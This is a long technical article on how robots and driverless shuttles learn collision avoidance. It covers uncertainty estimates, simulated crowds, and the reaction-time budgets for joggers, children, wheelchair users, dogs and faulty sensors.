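# Learned collision avoidance around unusual pedestrians, animals and faulty sensor readings

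## How robots learn to avoid pedestrians and why unusual ones cause trouble

Learned collision avoidance steers mobile robots and driverless vehicles among people using rules that a computer has worked out from examples, rather than rules written by an engineer. It is part of a field called social navigation or crowd navigation. The field's first machines were museum tour-guide robots in the late 1990s, according to Kabir and Mysorewala's (2025) survey, *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots*. The methods now extend to larger machines. A University of Waterloo thesis, *Human-aware Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Pedestrian-rich Unstructured Environments*, develops them for vehicles in shared spaces such as airport terminals.

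The rule a robot learns is called a policy, and it turns what the robot observes into its next movement. A policy usually works well around people who move like those in its training data. It works less well around atypical pedestrians, meaning people or animals whose movement or appearance the training data barely cover, such as someone walking backwards with one end of a sofa or a loose dog. A sensor that returns meaningless readings for half a second causes a related problem, because the policy then receives numbers unlike any it had in training.

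### From sensor reading to movement

*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small wheeled robot whose software works in separate stages, so a single decision can be traced through each one. The robot carries a LiDAR, a laser that spins about six times a second and measures the distance to whatever its beam hits. Each turn produces a ring of distances, without identifying the objects or measuring their speeds.

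The detector, a neural network trained beforehand, picks out the parts of the ring that look like people. Its developers report an average precision of 70.3%, a score that drops when the network misses people or marks people who are not there. The tracker then links each new detection to earlier ones to build a track, a record of one object's position and speed over time. It uses a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts the object's current position and then corrects the prediction with the new measurement, weighting the two by how noisy each is assumed to be. Yao and colleagues set those noise values by hand. They also kept a track only if the detector had found the object in more than 90% of the frames since it first appeared. That rule removes false detections, but it can also remove a real person whom the detector finds only intermittently.

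A trajectory predictor (another trained network) uses the tracks to forecast each person's position over the next five time steps. The policy takes the current positions, the forecasts and the robot's speed and goal, and outputs a forward velocity and a sideways velocity. The wheels move the robot at those velocities, and the process repeats with the next laser sweep.

The detector, the predictor and the policy are learned, while the tracker is conventional software with hand-set constants. An unusual pedestrian can cause any of the learned parts to fail, and each failure affects the parts that come after it. If the detector misses a person, the tracker has nothing to follow and the predictor has nothing to forecast, so the policy steers the robot as if the floor there were empty.

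Some designs merge the stages. Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, trained a single network that turns laser scans directly into speed commands. Part of the network still estimates where people are and how fast they move, but there is no tracker, and the steering part also receives the processed scan. A person the network fails to recognise therefore still registers as an obstacle. This mattered in one test where the obstacles were simulated people standing still. Two older policies, SARL and CADRL, which received only the list of detected people, hit them in 20.0% and 36.3% of episodes, compared with 0.0% for the merged network.

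### Reinforcement learning in one episode

Most policies in this field are trained with reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. At each time step, the policy receives an observation and outputs an action. The simulator then updates the simulated world and returns a number called the reward. Training adjusts the network to increase the total reward over an episode, usually counting later rewards slightly less than earlier ones.

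Take an episode in the simulator of Van Der Meer and colleagues. Five simulated people and three fixed obstacles share a space with the robot, which has a goal to reach and acts every 0.25 seconds. Reaching the goal earns +1. Hitting a person costs 0.5, and hitting an obstacle costs 0.05. Coming too close costs something as well: if the gap d between the robot and the nearest person is below 0.2 metres, that step's reward is

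−(0.2 − d) × 0.25 / 2.

Two further terms, with small weights, reward progress towards the goal and discourage spinning.

Suppose the robot passes 10 centimetres from someone for one full second and then reaches the goal. The discomfort penalty is (0.2 − 0.1) × 0.25 / 2 = 0.0125 at each of the four steps, or 0.05 in total, so the robot scores about 0.95 for the episode. If the robot had hit the person instead, it would have scored around −0.5. The network learns very little from one episode, so Yao and colleagues trained theirs for 20 million steps, in 128 copies of the simulator running in parallel.

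If a shortcut has a probability p of hitting someone, its expected reward is (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−0.5), or 1 − 1.5p, ignoring the small terms and the discount. A 1% chance of a collision lowers the expected reward by 0.015, little more than the penalty for spending a quarter of a second 10 centimetres from a stranger. Yao and colleagues chose +10 for the goal and −20 for a collision, which doubles the expected penalty for the same risk relative to the reward for arriving. In both designs, p is the frequency of collisions *in the simulator*. If the simulated people are good at getting out of the way, squeezing past them carries little expected penalty, and training will favour it.

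### The people in the simulator

This kind of learner has to collide many times before it learns to avoid people, so researchers cannot train it among the public. They could use recordings of real crowds instead, but recorded people cannot react to the robot. Nguyen, Shcherbyna and colleagues (2026) make this point in *GROVE* about SocNavBench, a simulator that replays real pedestrians along fixed paths. Researchers therefore mostly fill their simulators with agents that follow a formula. In CrowdNav, which Kabir and Mysorewala call the most popular simulator in the field, the formula is either ORCA or the social force model.

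In optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), each agent works out which velocities would lead to a collision with each neighbour within a set time. It then makes half of the change needed to avoid the collision, assuming that the neighbour follows the same rule and will make the other half. From the remaining velocities, the agent chooses the one closest to its preferred velocity. The agents exchange no messages, and do not need to as long as they all follow the rule.

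The social force model is older and comes from physics. Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, treat a walker as a particle under several pushes and pulls. One of them draws the walker back to a desired velocity:

acceleration = (desired velocity − current velocity) / τ,

where τ, the relaxation time, is 0.5 seconds in their simulations and desired speeds average 1.34 metres per second. Other terms push the walker away from walls and from other people, more strongly the closer they are. To illustrate, put a walker with this average speed at a standstill with free space ahead. After one second the formula has it back at 86% of its desired speed, about 1.16 metres per second. Nobody in such a crowd stops to read a message.

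Yao and colleagues plotted the two formulas side by side and found that ORCA walkers turn more sharply and pass closer to one another. More importantly here, the simulated people in both keep heading for a destination and make way for others. Helbing and Molnár included a random term in their model to cover accidental or deliberate departures from the usual rules of motion, but left it out of their simulations for simplicity. They also meant the model for routine situations, in which people react almost automatically, and held that new or complex situations call for other models. Roboticists adopted the formula but have mostly paid less attention to that restriction.

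Current work still relies on the social force model. *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) trains its robot among social-force pedestrians with lifelike animation and random destinations, and describes the resulting crowds as close to real ones. Random destinations vary where people walk much more than how they walk. Nguyen and colleagues criticise most simulators for giving every agent the same behaviour, which they consider one source of the gap between simulation and reality. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) argues that simulated behaviour can never go beyond what the chosen model allows, and extracts its training crowds from ordinary video instead.

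### When the crowd changes

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system is trained in and those it is used in. Some shifts are harmless. When Yao and colleagues tested a policy trained among ORCA walkers in a crowd of social-force walkers, collisions fell from 2.93% of episodes to 1.04%, presumably because the social-force walkers kept their distance better.

A shift in who gives way is far more dangerous. Anyone who builds a training crowd must choose whether the simulated people react to the robot at all. Yao and colleagues trained some policies in a crowd that avoided the robot and others in a crowd that ignored it, and then tested both sorts in both crowds. The collision rates were:

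| Crowd in training | Tested where people avoid the robot | Tested where people ignore the robot |
|---|---|---|
| People avoid the robot | 0.93% | 49.52% |
| People ignore the robot | 0.08% | 2.93% |

A policy that performed almost perfectly among considerate pedestrians hit someone in half of the episodes when the pedestrians were no longer considerate. Its inputs already included an estimate of how wrong the forecasts of pedestrians' movements might be, so that estimate alone was not enough to prevent collisions.

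Suppose, for example, that a robot with a radius of 0.2 metres meets a person with a radius of 0.3 metres head-on. Their centres must be at least 0.5 metres apart sideways for them to pass without colliding. In a cooperative crowd each side moves aside by about half of that distance, so the robot learns in training to swerve about 25 centimetres, since a wider swerve wastes time. If the person is looking at a phone and walks straight on, this swerve leaves the pair 25 centimetres short. At a combined speed of 2.34 metres per second, they cover the last two metres in under a second, which leaves the robot three or four decisions to recover. A person close ahead who does not turn hardly ever appeared in training, so training had little chance to correct the network's output in that situation.

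A policy network returns a velocity for any input, with no warning that the velocity may be wrong. The output looks just as definite for a pedestrian who will not yield as for one who will. In this sense a policy can be confidently wrong, a danger that Lütjens, Everett and How (2018) raised in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*.

The table also points to a partial remedy, training among people who ignore the robot. The practice is common, and Van Der Meer and colleagues follow it so that their policy does all the avoiding. But the people in such a crowd still make way for one another and walk steadily towards a goal, so the training doesn't prepare the policy for someone who stops suddenly or turns back. Kabir and Mysorewala similarly find that policies across the field tend to do well in one type of crowd and fail in unfamiliar ones. Only about half of the works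 they surveyed had run on a physical robot, so the size of the problem outside simulation is hard to judge.

### Model uncertainty and observation noise

If the policy's output gives no warning, the warning has to come from a separate measure of uncertainty, which should distinidguish between two kinds. Observation noise is random error in sensor readings. For example, when a woman stands still two metres from the robot, successive laser sweeps might place her at 2.03, 1.98 and 2.01 metres. More training would not reduce this scatter, but a better sensor would. Model uncertainty comes from too little relevant training data. When a man rides past on an electric unicycle, the laser might locate him to the centimetre, but if the trajectory predictor's training data contained no unicycles, its forecast of his next two seconds will be little better than a guess. Training the predictor on recordings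 of unicycle riders would reduce this uncertainty.

Epistemic uncertainty is doubt that data can reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains, including randomness from sensor noise. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, warn that this division is a modelling convention and that the same variation may count as either kind, depending on the model and its inputs. For example, whether a pedestrian will turn left at a corner may seem purely random if the predictor receives only positions, but a predictor that also receives the direction of the pedestrian's head could learn some of that variation.

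One of two common techniques for estimating model uncertainty is the ensemble, a set of networks, often five, that engineers train separately for the same task from different random starting points. The networks' outputs should agree on familiar inputs but may differ where training data were thin, so the spread of the outputs is a measure of uncertainty. An ensemble of five needs five times as much computation to train and five times as much storage as a single network.

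Monte Carlo dropout produces a similar spread of answers from a single network. Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's units, normally only during training, so that the units don't depend too heavily on one another. If engineers leave it on when the network is in use and run the same input many times, the answers differ slightly, and engineers can again use the variation as a measure of uncertainty.

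### Rare collisions and ordinary pedestrians

A measure of uncertainty is only useful if the robot responds to it sensibly. The robot should avoid the rare collision with a person its training did not cover, but it should also reach its destination without treating everyone on the pavement as a threat, and these aims conflict.

Suppose a delivery robot passes 10,000 pedestrians in a month, and one in a thousand is atypical. If its novelty detector catches all ten of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the robot gets about 100 false alarms for ten true ones. If it makes an emergency stop at every alarm, about ten in eleven stops are unnecessary, and some will cause trouble for people walking behind it. If it only passes half a metre wider at each alarm, the false alarms do little harm.

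Making the robot more cautious around everyone doesn't solve the problem either. The system of Yao and colleagues has a setting that limits how much the robot may intrude on the space around people during an episode. When they relaxed it from its strictest value to its loosest, the average time to the goal fell from 18.5 to 13.0 seconds, but collisions rose from 2.80% to 6.24%. Too much caution of this kind can leave robots stopped and unable to proceed. The setting applies to everyone at once, so tightening it to protect one unusual pedestrian also slows the robot around all the normal ones.

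The alternative is regional avoidance, in which the robot keeps away from the part of the scene where its uncertainty is high and moves normally elsewhere. This requires a better uncertainty estimate than a general alarm would, because the robot has to link the uncertainty to a particular person or direction while there is still time to steer.

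## Listing the unusual cases and the time each one leaves

A robot has less time to steer around an unusual pedestrian when the pedestrian approaches quickly or when the sensors are slow to show anything odd. The robot can measure a runner's speed from a distance, but someone about to turn into its path looks ordinary until the turn. It therefore helps to sort the cases by what the robot could detect.

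### What the robot could notice

Some pedestrians, such as runners, people who stop suddenly and people who zigzag, have an unusual speed or path. The detector still recognises them as people, and the tracker can usually follow them. The trajectory predictor goes wrong first, because it was trained on people who walk steadily towards a goal. The robot can catch the error by comparing each forecast with the position it measures one step later. It can identify a runner more simply, from the speed recorded in the track.

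Other pedestrians move normally but interact with the robot in an unusual way. Someone who ignores it may walk in a straight line at an ordinary pace, so the detector, the tracker and the forecast can all be right. The policy fails first, because it relies on the pedestrian to make half of the swerve. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) describes fieldwork in a business district where hurried pedestrians, many looking down at their phones, often met knee-high delivery robots, which led to abrupt stops and near-collisions. People can also interfere on purpose. For *Robots Among Us*, students observing delivery robots in San José kept a tally that covered attempts to move or block the robot as well as close calls with people and animals. The sign of these cases is that the pedestrian does not give way when most people would.

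When a pedestrian or animal looks unusual, the detector is the first part to fail. A network trained to recognize walking people in laser readings may miss a dog or a wheelchair user, and it may detect a person pushing a bicycle but not the bicycle. The laser still hits whatever the detector misses, so the usable signal is a cluster of readings that belongs to no detected person or known wall, and it is present from the first sweep.

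Yao and colleagues' 90% detection rule for keeping a track can also add a delay. If the detector misses a dog once near the start, the dog's track cannot pass before the eleventh frame, about 1.7 seconds after the first at six sweeps a second.

Sensor faults corrupt the data before it reaches the detector. Noise makes walls and parked cars appear to jitter, and missing readings leave gaps in the ring of distances. Frozen values are harder to spot because each sweep looks plausible by itself. But if the robot is driving towards a wall at 1 metre per second, the wall should come 25 centimetres closer every quarter of a second, so two identical sweeps while the wheels are turning point to a fault.

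### Measured speeds

*Outdoor Walking Speeds of Apparently Healthy Adults* (Murtagh, Mair and colleagues, 2020) pooled 35 studies with 14,015 participants. The average walking speed was 1.31 metres per second at a usual pace, 0.82 at a slow pace and 1.72 at a fast pace. The review excluded studies devoted to people with walking difficulties, so many pedestrians will be slower than these averages.

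Joggers move at about twice the usual walking speed. Popular Science's *Humans naturally fall into energy-efficient speeds when they run* describes a study that combined treadmill tests with fitness-tracker data from 4,645 joggers. The most energy-efficient speeds averaged 2.65 metres per second for women and 3.35 for men, and similar joggers outdoors chose much the same speeds. The treadmill runners were healthy young adults, so the averages may not hold for everyone. Still, the Federal Highway Administration's *Shared-Use Path Level of Service Calculator* (2006), a planning tool for American paths, gives a mean of 2.9 metres per second for runners, between those two averages.

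The figures for children come from a trial of badminton lessons, *The Effectiveness of a Primary School Based Badminton Intervention*. Children aged 6–7 ran 10 metres in an average of 2.85 seconds (about 3.5 metres per second), and those aged 10–11 took 2.4 seconds (about 4.2 metres per second). Children spend much of a 10-metre sprint accelerating, so a child already at full speed would be moving faster than these averages.

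Dogs are much faster still. Hugel, Manfredi and Tomlinson (2026), in *Acoustic myography of the biceps and triceps brachii muscles during retrieving drills*, timed 14 trained retrievers running 91 metres to a dropped bird at an average of 9.0 metres per second. A dog starting from rest takes time to reach that speed. Farr, Gabrysiak and colleagues (2023), in *Functional measurement of canine muscular fitness*, measured two Labradors sprinting from a lying position, which averaged about 5 metres per second over the first 5 metres and just over 8 metres per second over the next 5. These were all fit working or sporting dogs, and many pets are presumably slower.

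Wheelchair speeds are less certain. A table of American path users on the website Corada gives a mean of 6 kilometres per hour (1.7 metres per second) for manual wheelchairs, based on only 6 users, and 9 kilometres per hour (2.5 metres per second) for powered ones, based on only 12.

### The time budget of a delivery robot

Suppose a robot first detects someone 8 metres away who is coming straight towards it. If the robot moves at speed u and the other party at speed v, they meet after

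t = 8 / (u + v) seconds.

The vehicle in *Towards Autonomous and Safe Last-mile Deliveries with AI-augmented Self-driving Delivery Robots* (2023) covered 50 metres in 50 seconds, so a robot speed of 1 metre per second is realistic. If a walker approaches at 1.31 metres per second, the two close an 8-metre gap at 2.31 metres per second, which leaves about 3.5 seconds. That is enough time for 13 observations at one every 0.25 seconds.

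The robot has to both decide what to do and stop within that time. *Safety Stopping and Collision Avoidance Test Procedure v1.2* (2025), from the University of Lincoln, allows at most 0.5 seconds between detection and the start of the robot's response. The best available figure for braking is a remark, quoted in New Equipment Digest's *Are We Safe with Robots?*, that a delivery robot whose system fails comes to a slow stop within 30 centimetres. The remark is not a measurement and doesn't include a speed. At 1 metre per second, it implies a gentle deceleration of about 1.7 metres per second squared and 0.6 seconds of braking. The robot would cover 0.5 metres while reacting and 0.3 while braking, stopping in 0.8 metres and 1.1 seconds.

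Meanwhile the other party keeps coming and covers another 1.1v metres. To be at rest before they meet, the robot must begin its response while the gap is still 0.8 + 1.1v metres, which leaves

(8 − 0.8 − 1.1v) / (1 + v) seconds

for judging the situation. The walker leaves 2.5 seconds. The results for the others are:

| Approaching | Speed (m/s) | Time until they meet | Observations | Time left for judging |
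|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, usual pace | 1.31 | 3.5 s | 13 | 2.5 s |
| Walker, fast pace | 1.72 | 2.9 s | 11 | 2.0 s |
| Powered wheelchair | 2.5 | 2.3 s | 9 | 1.3 s |
| Jogger | 2.65–3.35 | 2.2–1.8 s | 8–7 | 1.2–0.8 s |
| Sprinting child, 6–7 | 3.5 | 1.8 s | 7 | 0.7 s |
| Sprinting child, 10–11 | 4.2 | 1.5 s | 6 | 0.5 s |
| Dog starting from rest | 5, then 8 | 1.2 s | 4 | 0.1 s |
| Dog at full speed | 9.0 | 0.8 s | 3 | none |

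If the robot reacts late, it cannot count on the other party to avoid the collision. American path designers allow users 2.5 seconds to notice something and react, according to Corada's *Stopping distance*, but a jogger and the robot meet in less time than that.

Many robots are also faster than 1 metre per second. The ones delivering food in Philadelphia travel at about 5 miles per hour, or 2.2 metres per second, according to Fox 29's *Food delivery robot struck by truck while crossing street in Philadelphia*. To stop in 30 centimetres from that speed, a robot would have to brake about as hard as a car in an emergency, which hardly fits the description of a slow stop. With the gentler deceleration, it needs 2.6 metres and 1.8 seconds to stop. That reduces the time for judging a walker from 2.5 seconds to 0.8 and leaves no time for judging a jogger at 3.35 metres per second. *Robust Route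 Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (2025) considers speeds of up to 10 kilometres per hour, and at that top speed the robot has only about 0.4 seconds to judge even a walker.

### The time budget of a slow shuttle

A driverless shuttle is heavier and faster, and it carries people. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Configure Automated Shuttle Speed and Signaling Systems* (2025) describes two shuttles that ran through Rochester, Minnesota, at up to about 11 miles per hour, or 4.9 metres per second. If a shuttle at that speed has the same reaction time of 0.5 seconds and brakes firmly at 3 metres per second squared, it covers 2.5 metres while reacting and 4.9² / (2 × 3) = 4.0 metres while braking, so it stops in 6.5 metres and 2.1 seconds.

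If somebody steps out from behind a parked van 8 metres ahead and stands still, the shuttle has 0.3 seconds to spare. If that person walks towards it, the shuttle needs 9.3 metres even if it responds at once, and about 15.5 metres if it watches for one second first. A laser sensor can easily detect a person at that distance on an open street, but not when a van blocks the beam.

Braking harder would shorten these distances but could injure passengers. Digital Trends' *Self driving shuttle services halted after passenger injury* reports an injury aboard a shuttle that made an emergency stop from just 7.1 miles per hour. Slowing down in advance is gentler. At 7.1 miles per hour, with the same firm braking, the shuttle could track the approaching walker for 0.6 seconds before braking and still stop in time. Real shuttles may do worse than this calculation suggests. In track tests in the Joint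 Research Centre's *Low-Speed Automated Driving (LSAD) shuttle testing* (2026), a model common in European trials fell short of the minimum safety level in EU rules.

### Which cases past movement can settle

Whether half a second is enough depends on how accurately the robot can measure speed. If each position has a random error of size σ, and the robot fits a straight line through n positions taken 0.25 seconds apart, the typical error in speed is

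σ / (0.25 × √(n(n² − 1) / 12)).

With 3 centimetres of position error, two observations give the speed to within about 0.17 metres per second, easily enough to tell a fast walker from a slow jogger, whose speeds differ by 0.93. With 10 centimetres of error, for example when a detector's estimate jumps from one leg to the other, the speed error after two observations is 0.57. The robot then needs four observations, spanning 0.75 seconds, to reduce it to 0.18. A jogger leaves the robot about that much time, but a sprinting older child leaves less.

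It is better for the robot to give a pedestrian more room as their measured speed rises than to raise an alarm above a fixed speed, because the time budget doesn't depend on whether the person counts as a runner. People generally find running more comfortable than walking from about 2 metres per second, according to *Why humans choose running over walking* (2012). But the change is gradual, and *Overground gait transitions are not sharp but involve gradually changing walk–run mixtures* found that people mix the two over a range of average speeds. A cut-off at 2 metres per second would also catch many ordinary walkers. A worked example in the Federal Highway Administration's *Evaluation of Safety, Design, and Operation of Shared-Use Paths* (2006) uses pedestrians who average 5.5 kilometres per hour with a standard deviation of 1.6. If their speeds follow a normal distribution, about one in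 seven exceeds 2 metres per second.

Zigzagging takes longer to recognise than speed. If someone changes direction once a second, the robot must watch for about two seconds to see two turns, which uses up most of the 2.5 seconds this walker leaves. A pedestrian who ignores the robot is even harder to recognise. The robot must start braking when the gap is 2.2 metres, so if considerate people begin to swerve at 4 metres, it has under 0.8 seconds to notice that this pedestrian has not swerved. In that time, a considerate walker making a steady 25-centimetre swerve would have moved only about 11 centimetres sideways, which is easy to miss if the position error is 10 centimetres.

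When movement changes suddenly, the robot's available time starts at the change. A robot following 2 metres behind a slow walker who suddenly stops has 1.2 seconds to notice, which is enough. But a walker about to pass 1 metre to the side can turn and reach the robot in under 0.8 seconds, and the robot needs 1.1 seconds to stop. A record of the walker's past movement doesn't help here, so the robot has to leave more room or slow down before passing.

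The robot has to recognise dogs, and people whom the detector misses, at first sight. A wheelchair user moves slowly enough for the robot to judge by speed, but only once it has a track. It has no time to build a track for a dog running at full speed, and slowing down adds little time, because even a parked robot would have only 0.9 seconds. But a lower speed can let the robot stop before the dog arrives. At 0.5 metres per second, it could just stop in time if it braked immediately. To watch the dog for a full second while driving at its normal speed, the robot would have to detect the dog almost 21 metres away.

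Each entry below gives the time available to judge the case before a delivery robot moving at 1 metre per second must begin to stop. The time starts when the robot detects the obstacle, at 8 metres unless the entry gives another distance.

| Case | First stage to fail | Usable signal | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jogger | Trajectory predictor | Speed in the track | 0.8–1.2 s |
| Sprinting child | Trajectory predictor | Speed in the track, if positions are accurate | 0.5–0.7 s |
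| Sudden stop | Trajectory predictor | Measured position falls short of the forecast | 1.2 s at a following distance of 2 m |
| Zigzag | Trajectory predictor | Repeated changes of direction | About 2.5 s; none after a sharp turn from 1 m to the side |
| Pedestrian who ignores the robot | Policy | No swerve when one is due | 0.8 s if due at 4 m |
| Wheelchair user | Detector | Laser readings that match no detected person | 1.3 s (powered), 2.0 s (manual) |
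| Person pushing a bicycle | Detector | Unexplained readings beside a detected person | About 2.5 s at walking pace |
| Running dog | Detector | Unexplained readings at first sight | 0–0.1 s |
| Noisy readings | Sensor | Fixed objects appear to jitter | That of whoever the fault hides, less the time to notice it |
| Missing readings | Sensor | Gaps in the sweep | As for noisy readings; the gap shows at once |
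| Frozen values | Sensor | Identical sweeps while the wheels turn | As for noisy readings; noticing takes at least 0.25 s |

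## Detecting unfamiliar obstacles by disagreement between networks

Each signal listed above suits one kind of case, such as tracked speed for a jogger or unexplained laser readings for a dog. No such list can be complete, so researchers have looked for a signal that works without a description of the unusual thing. One candidate is disagreement within an ensemble of networks, which should be greatest where the training data were sparse.

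### Driving slowly when the networks disagree

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, used disagreement between networks on a drone and a model car that learned from their own crashes. A robot needs some collisions to learn this way, but a fast one can wreck it. Kahn and colleagues therefore wanted the early collisions, when the robot's predictions are still poor, to be slow.

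Their network receives a small greyscale camera image and a candidate sequence of velocity commands. It outputs an unbounded number f, which the logistic function L(f) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)) converts into a probability of collision.

Kahn and colleagues used bootstrapping to train several networks that could make different predictions from the same image. Each network has its own training set, as large as the original, drawn at random with replacement from the recorded moments, so some moments appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. If the recordings contain a single moment with a chair in it, about two networks in five will never train on it, and their predictions about chairs can differ from those of the others. The networks also kept dropout switched on in use, so that each could produce many slightly different values of f.

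The robot then calculates a pessimistic probability of collision,

P = L(mean of f + λ × standard deviation of f),

where λ sets how much the disagreement counts, and it adds a cost proportional to P × speed². When the networks agree that the way is clear, P is small and the robot can go fast. When they disagree, P rises, and slowing down is an effective way to lower the cost, since half the speed means a quarter of the cost.

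In simulation, with 50 networks and a single cylinder to avoid, the drone's training collisions happened at lower speeds when it took the networks' disagreement into account. Kahn and colleagues tested whether any extra caution would have the same effect by replacing the standard deviation with a constant. The three smaller constants they tried made training no safer, and the largest made it safer but left the drone performing its task badly. Raising the penalty for a crash did not help either. So the disagreement carried some information about the surroundings.

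The results on real machines were more modest, partly because the computer could run only five networks fast enough. The real drone had substantially fewer collisions, especially at higher speeds, but took longer to approach its target speed. The model car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second, based on two repetitions of the experiment.

All the obstacles in these tests stood still. A slow bump into a pillar harms nobody, so a penalty based on speed made sense there. But people can walk into a robot that has already slowed down.

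### Predicting a collision for each heading

Lütjens and colleagues applied the same combination of bootstrapping and dropout to a moving pedestrian. At each time step, their robot, which exists only in simulation, observes the pedestrian's position, velocity and radius, and the position of its own goal. It keeps a short history of these observations and of its own movements, because a single position and velocity reveal little about what someone is doing. It then considers 11 short, straight movements, each with a different heading.

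For each heading, a long short-term memory network (LSTM) estimates the probability that moving in that direction leads to a collision. An LSTM reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. This one has only a single layer of 16 units. It accepts a history of any length, so it can give an estimate as soon as a pedestrian comes into view, which matters for fast-moving obstacles such as a running dog.

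The robot has five of these networks. Each starts from different random values and trains on its own random draw from the recorded episodes. The robot runs each network 20 times per heading, and in each run every unit has a 30% chance of being switched off. The robot then calculates the mean and variance of the 100 estimates for each heading. This takes 32 milliseconds on average on a small rented server, which leaves most of each quarter-second time step free.

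Lütjens and colleagues used networks that predict only collisions, so the variance in their predictions concerns only collisions. They decided against skipping collision prediction and measuring how much the outputs of several policies vary, because a policy balances several aims. Two policies might choose different velocities because they differ on the quickest way to the goal, and that difference would not indicate danger.

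### The cost of doubt

A model predictive controller chooses the movement. This is software that compares possible movements by their predicted cost, carries out one time step of the cheapest and then makes the comparison again. The cost of each heading is

λv × variance + λc × mean + λg × time to goal,

where the time to goal is a straight-line estimate from the end of the movement. After training, the weights are λv = 200, λc = 25 and λg = 2.

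Suppose the robot can go straight ahead or take a detour that adds one second. The networks' mean collision probability is 0.05 for both, but they disagree more about going straight. The total penalty for going straight is then 200 × 0.02 + 25 × 0.05 + 2 × 4 = 13.25.

| Heading | Mean | Variance | Time to goal | Cost | Cost without the variance term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0.05 | 0.02 | 4 s | 13.25 | 9.25 |
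| Detour | 0.05 | 0.001 | 5 s | 11.45 | 11.25 |

The variance term makes the robot take the detour instead of going straight. A mean of 0.05 with a variance of 0.02 could arise, for example, if 89 of the 100 estimates were zero and the other 11 were 0.45. The average hides those 11 estimates, but the variance term lets them affect the decision. At these weights, the robot will travel one second longer to reduce the variance by 0.01.

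The formula can also make a robot choose a heading on which all its networks predict a collision over one that most of them consider safe. This follows from the arithmetic, not from any of the experiments. Variance is highest when half of the estimates are 0 and half are 1, and it falls to zero when all of them are 1. Excluding travel time, a heading costs 25 if every estimate predicts a certain collision. It also costs 25 (200 × 0.109 + 25 × 0.125) if one estimate in eight predicts a certain collision and the others predict none, and about 44 if two in eight do. This can't happen with the pessimistic probability of Kahn and colleagues, because disagreement there can't push the estimate above 1.

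### Why steer away instead of slowing down

Kahn and colleagues tied the penalty for uncertainty to speed. Lütjens and colleagues deliberately did not, because stopping or slowing is not always safe. Their examples are a motorway, where a vehicle that brakes for no visible reason may be hit from behind, and people who mean to get in the robot's way. Stopping also fails to avoid the dog in the previous section, which reaches even a parked robot in 0.9 seconds.

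Slowing down also affects everyone around the robot. With a variance for each heading, the robot can instead keep its speed and avoid only the headings that lead towards the pedestrian causing the uncertainty.

Another common design hands control to a separate safety controller whenever a novelty detector's reading exceeds a threshold. In a workshop version of their paper, Lütjens and colleagues object that someone would first have to build a safety controller that can cope with a crowd. The handover can also cause a collision. If the learned policy plans to pass a pedestrian on the left and the safety controller plans to pass on the right, blending their commands to make the change gradual would send the robot straight into the pedestrian. A variance term avoids this because one controller makes every decision and increases its margin smoothly as uncertainty grows.

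These are good arguments against slowing as the only response, but slowing can still help. Steering away requires free space, which a narrow pavement may not have, and a lower speed shortens the stopping distance whatever caused the alarm. The method could use a set of candidates that vary in speed as well as heading.

### Why the penalty starts as a reward

A robot that avoids everything uncertain from the start of training learns very little, because at that stage everything is uncertain. Lütjens and colleagues therefore started λv, the weight on variance, at −50,000 and raised it linearly to 200. While the weight is negative, variance lowers the cost, so the robot seeks out headings on which its networks disagree. At the starting value, a variance of just 0.001 lowers the cost by 50, twice the amount that a certain collision adds. The weight stays negative for more than 99% of the increase,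 so the robot practises caution only at the very end.

They tested the schedule with a fixed obstacle between the robot and its goal. When the obstacle was some distance from the start, a constant λv and a rising one both led to almost no collisions. When it was close to the start, the robot with the constant weight never learned to go round it, and 80% of its runs ended in a collision. Its untrained networks gave no useful estimates, so the time term repeatedly drove it straight at the goal and into the obstacle. The robot with the rising weight explored other headings early and found a better policy after five training sessions on average.

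### An obstacle on the side that training left out

In the simplest test of the method, Lütjens and colleagues trained small networks to predict collisions from only two inputs, the robot's heading and the direction of an obstacle. The obstacle was always somewhere on the robot's right during training, and they then tested the networks with it on the left.

The networks' predictions were useless for headings that would have hit this obstacle, because they predicted a collision in some cases and a safe passage in others. But the variance was higher for headings towards the obstacle than for headings away from it, so a controller that penalises variance would stay well away from the obstacle. The robot passed close by on the familiar side, where the variance was low.

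This is the intended behaviour of regional avoidance, and it shows that disagreement between networks can be directional. The test was about as favourable as possible, because the new obstacle differed from the old ones in the only feature the networks observed, so nothing could make it look familiar. An unusual pedestrian is ordinary in most respects and could still look familiar to the networks.

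### Four kinds of corrupted input

The main experiments used the LSTM networks and one simulated pedestrian. In training, the pedestrian followed RVO, a reciprocal rule in the same family as ORCA, and the robot received exact observations. In testing, Lütjens and colleagues corrupted the observations by adding random errors (with standard deviations of 0.5 metres for position and 0.5 metres per second for velocity), dropping 20% of the observations, hiding the velocity, or hiding the position. The comparison robot had the same design and training, except that λv was set to zero.

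The figure for each condition is the sum of the variances of all the headings at each time step, averaged over 20 training sessions of 50 episodes each. Dividing it by 11 gives the average variance for a single heading, which can't exceed 0.25.

| Observations | Summed variance | Average per heading | Collisions compared with the robot that ignores variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.363 | 0.033 | Similar |
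| Noise added | 0.820 | 0.075 | Fewer |
| 20% dropped | 1.93 | 0.175 | Similar |
| Velocity hidden | 1.37 | 0.125 | Fewer |
| Position hidden | 2.41 | 0.219 | Fewer |

The variance rose in all four tests, by a factor of two to seven. The standard deviation of each figure was 0.134 or less, so the differences are clear. Collisions fell in three of the four tests.

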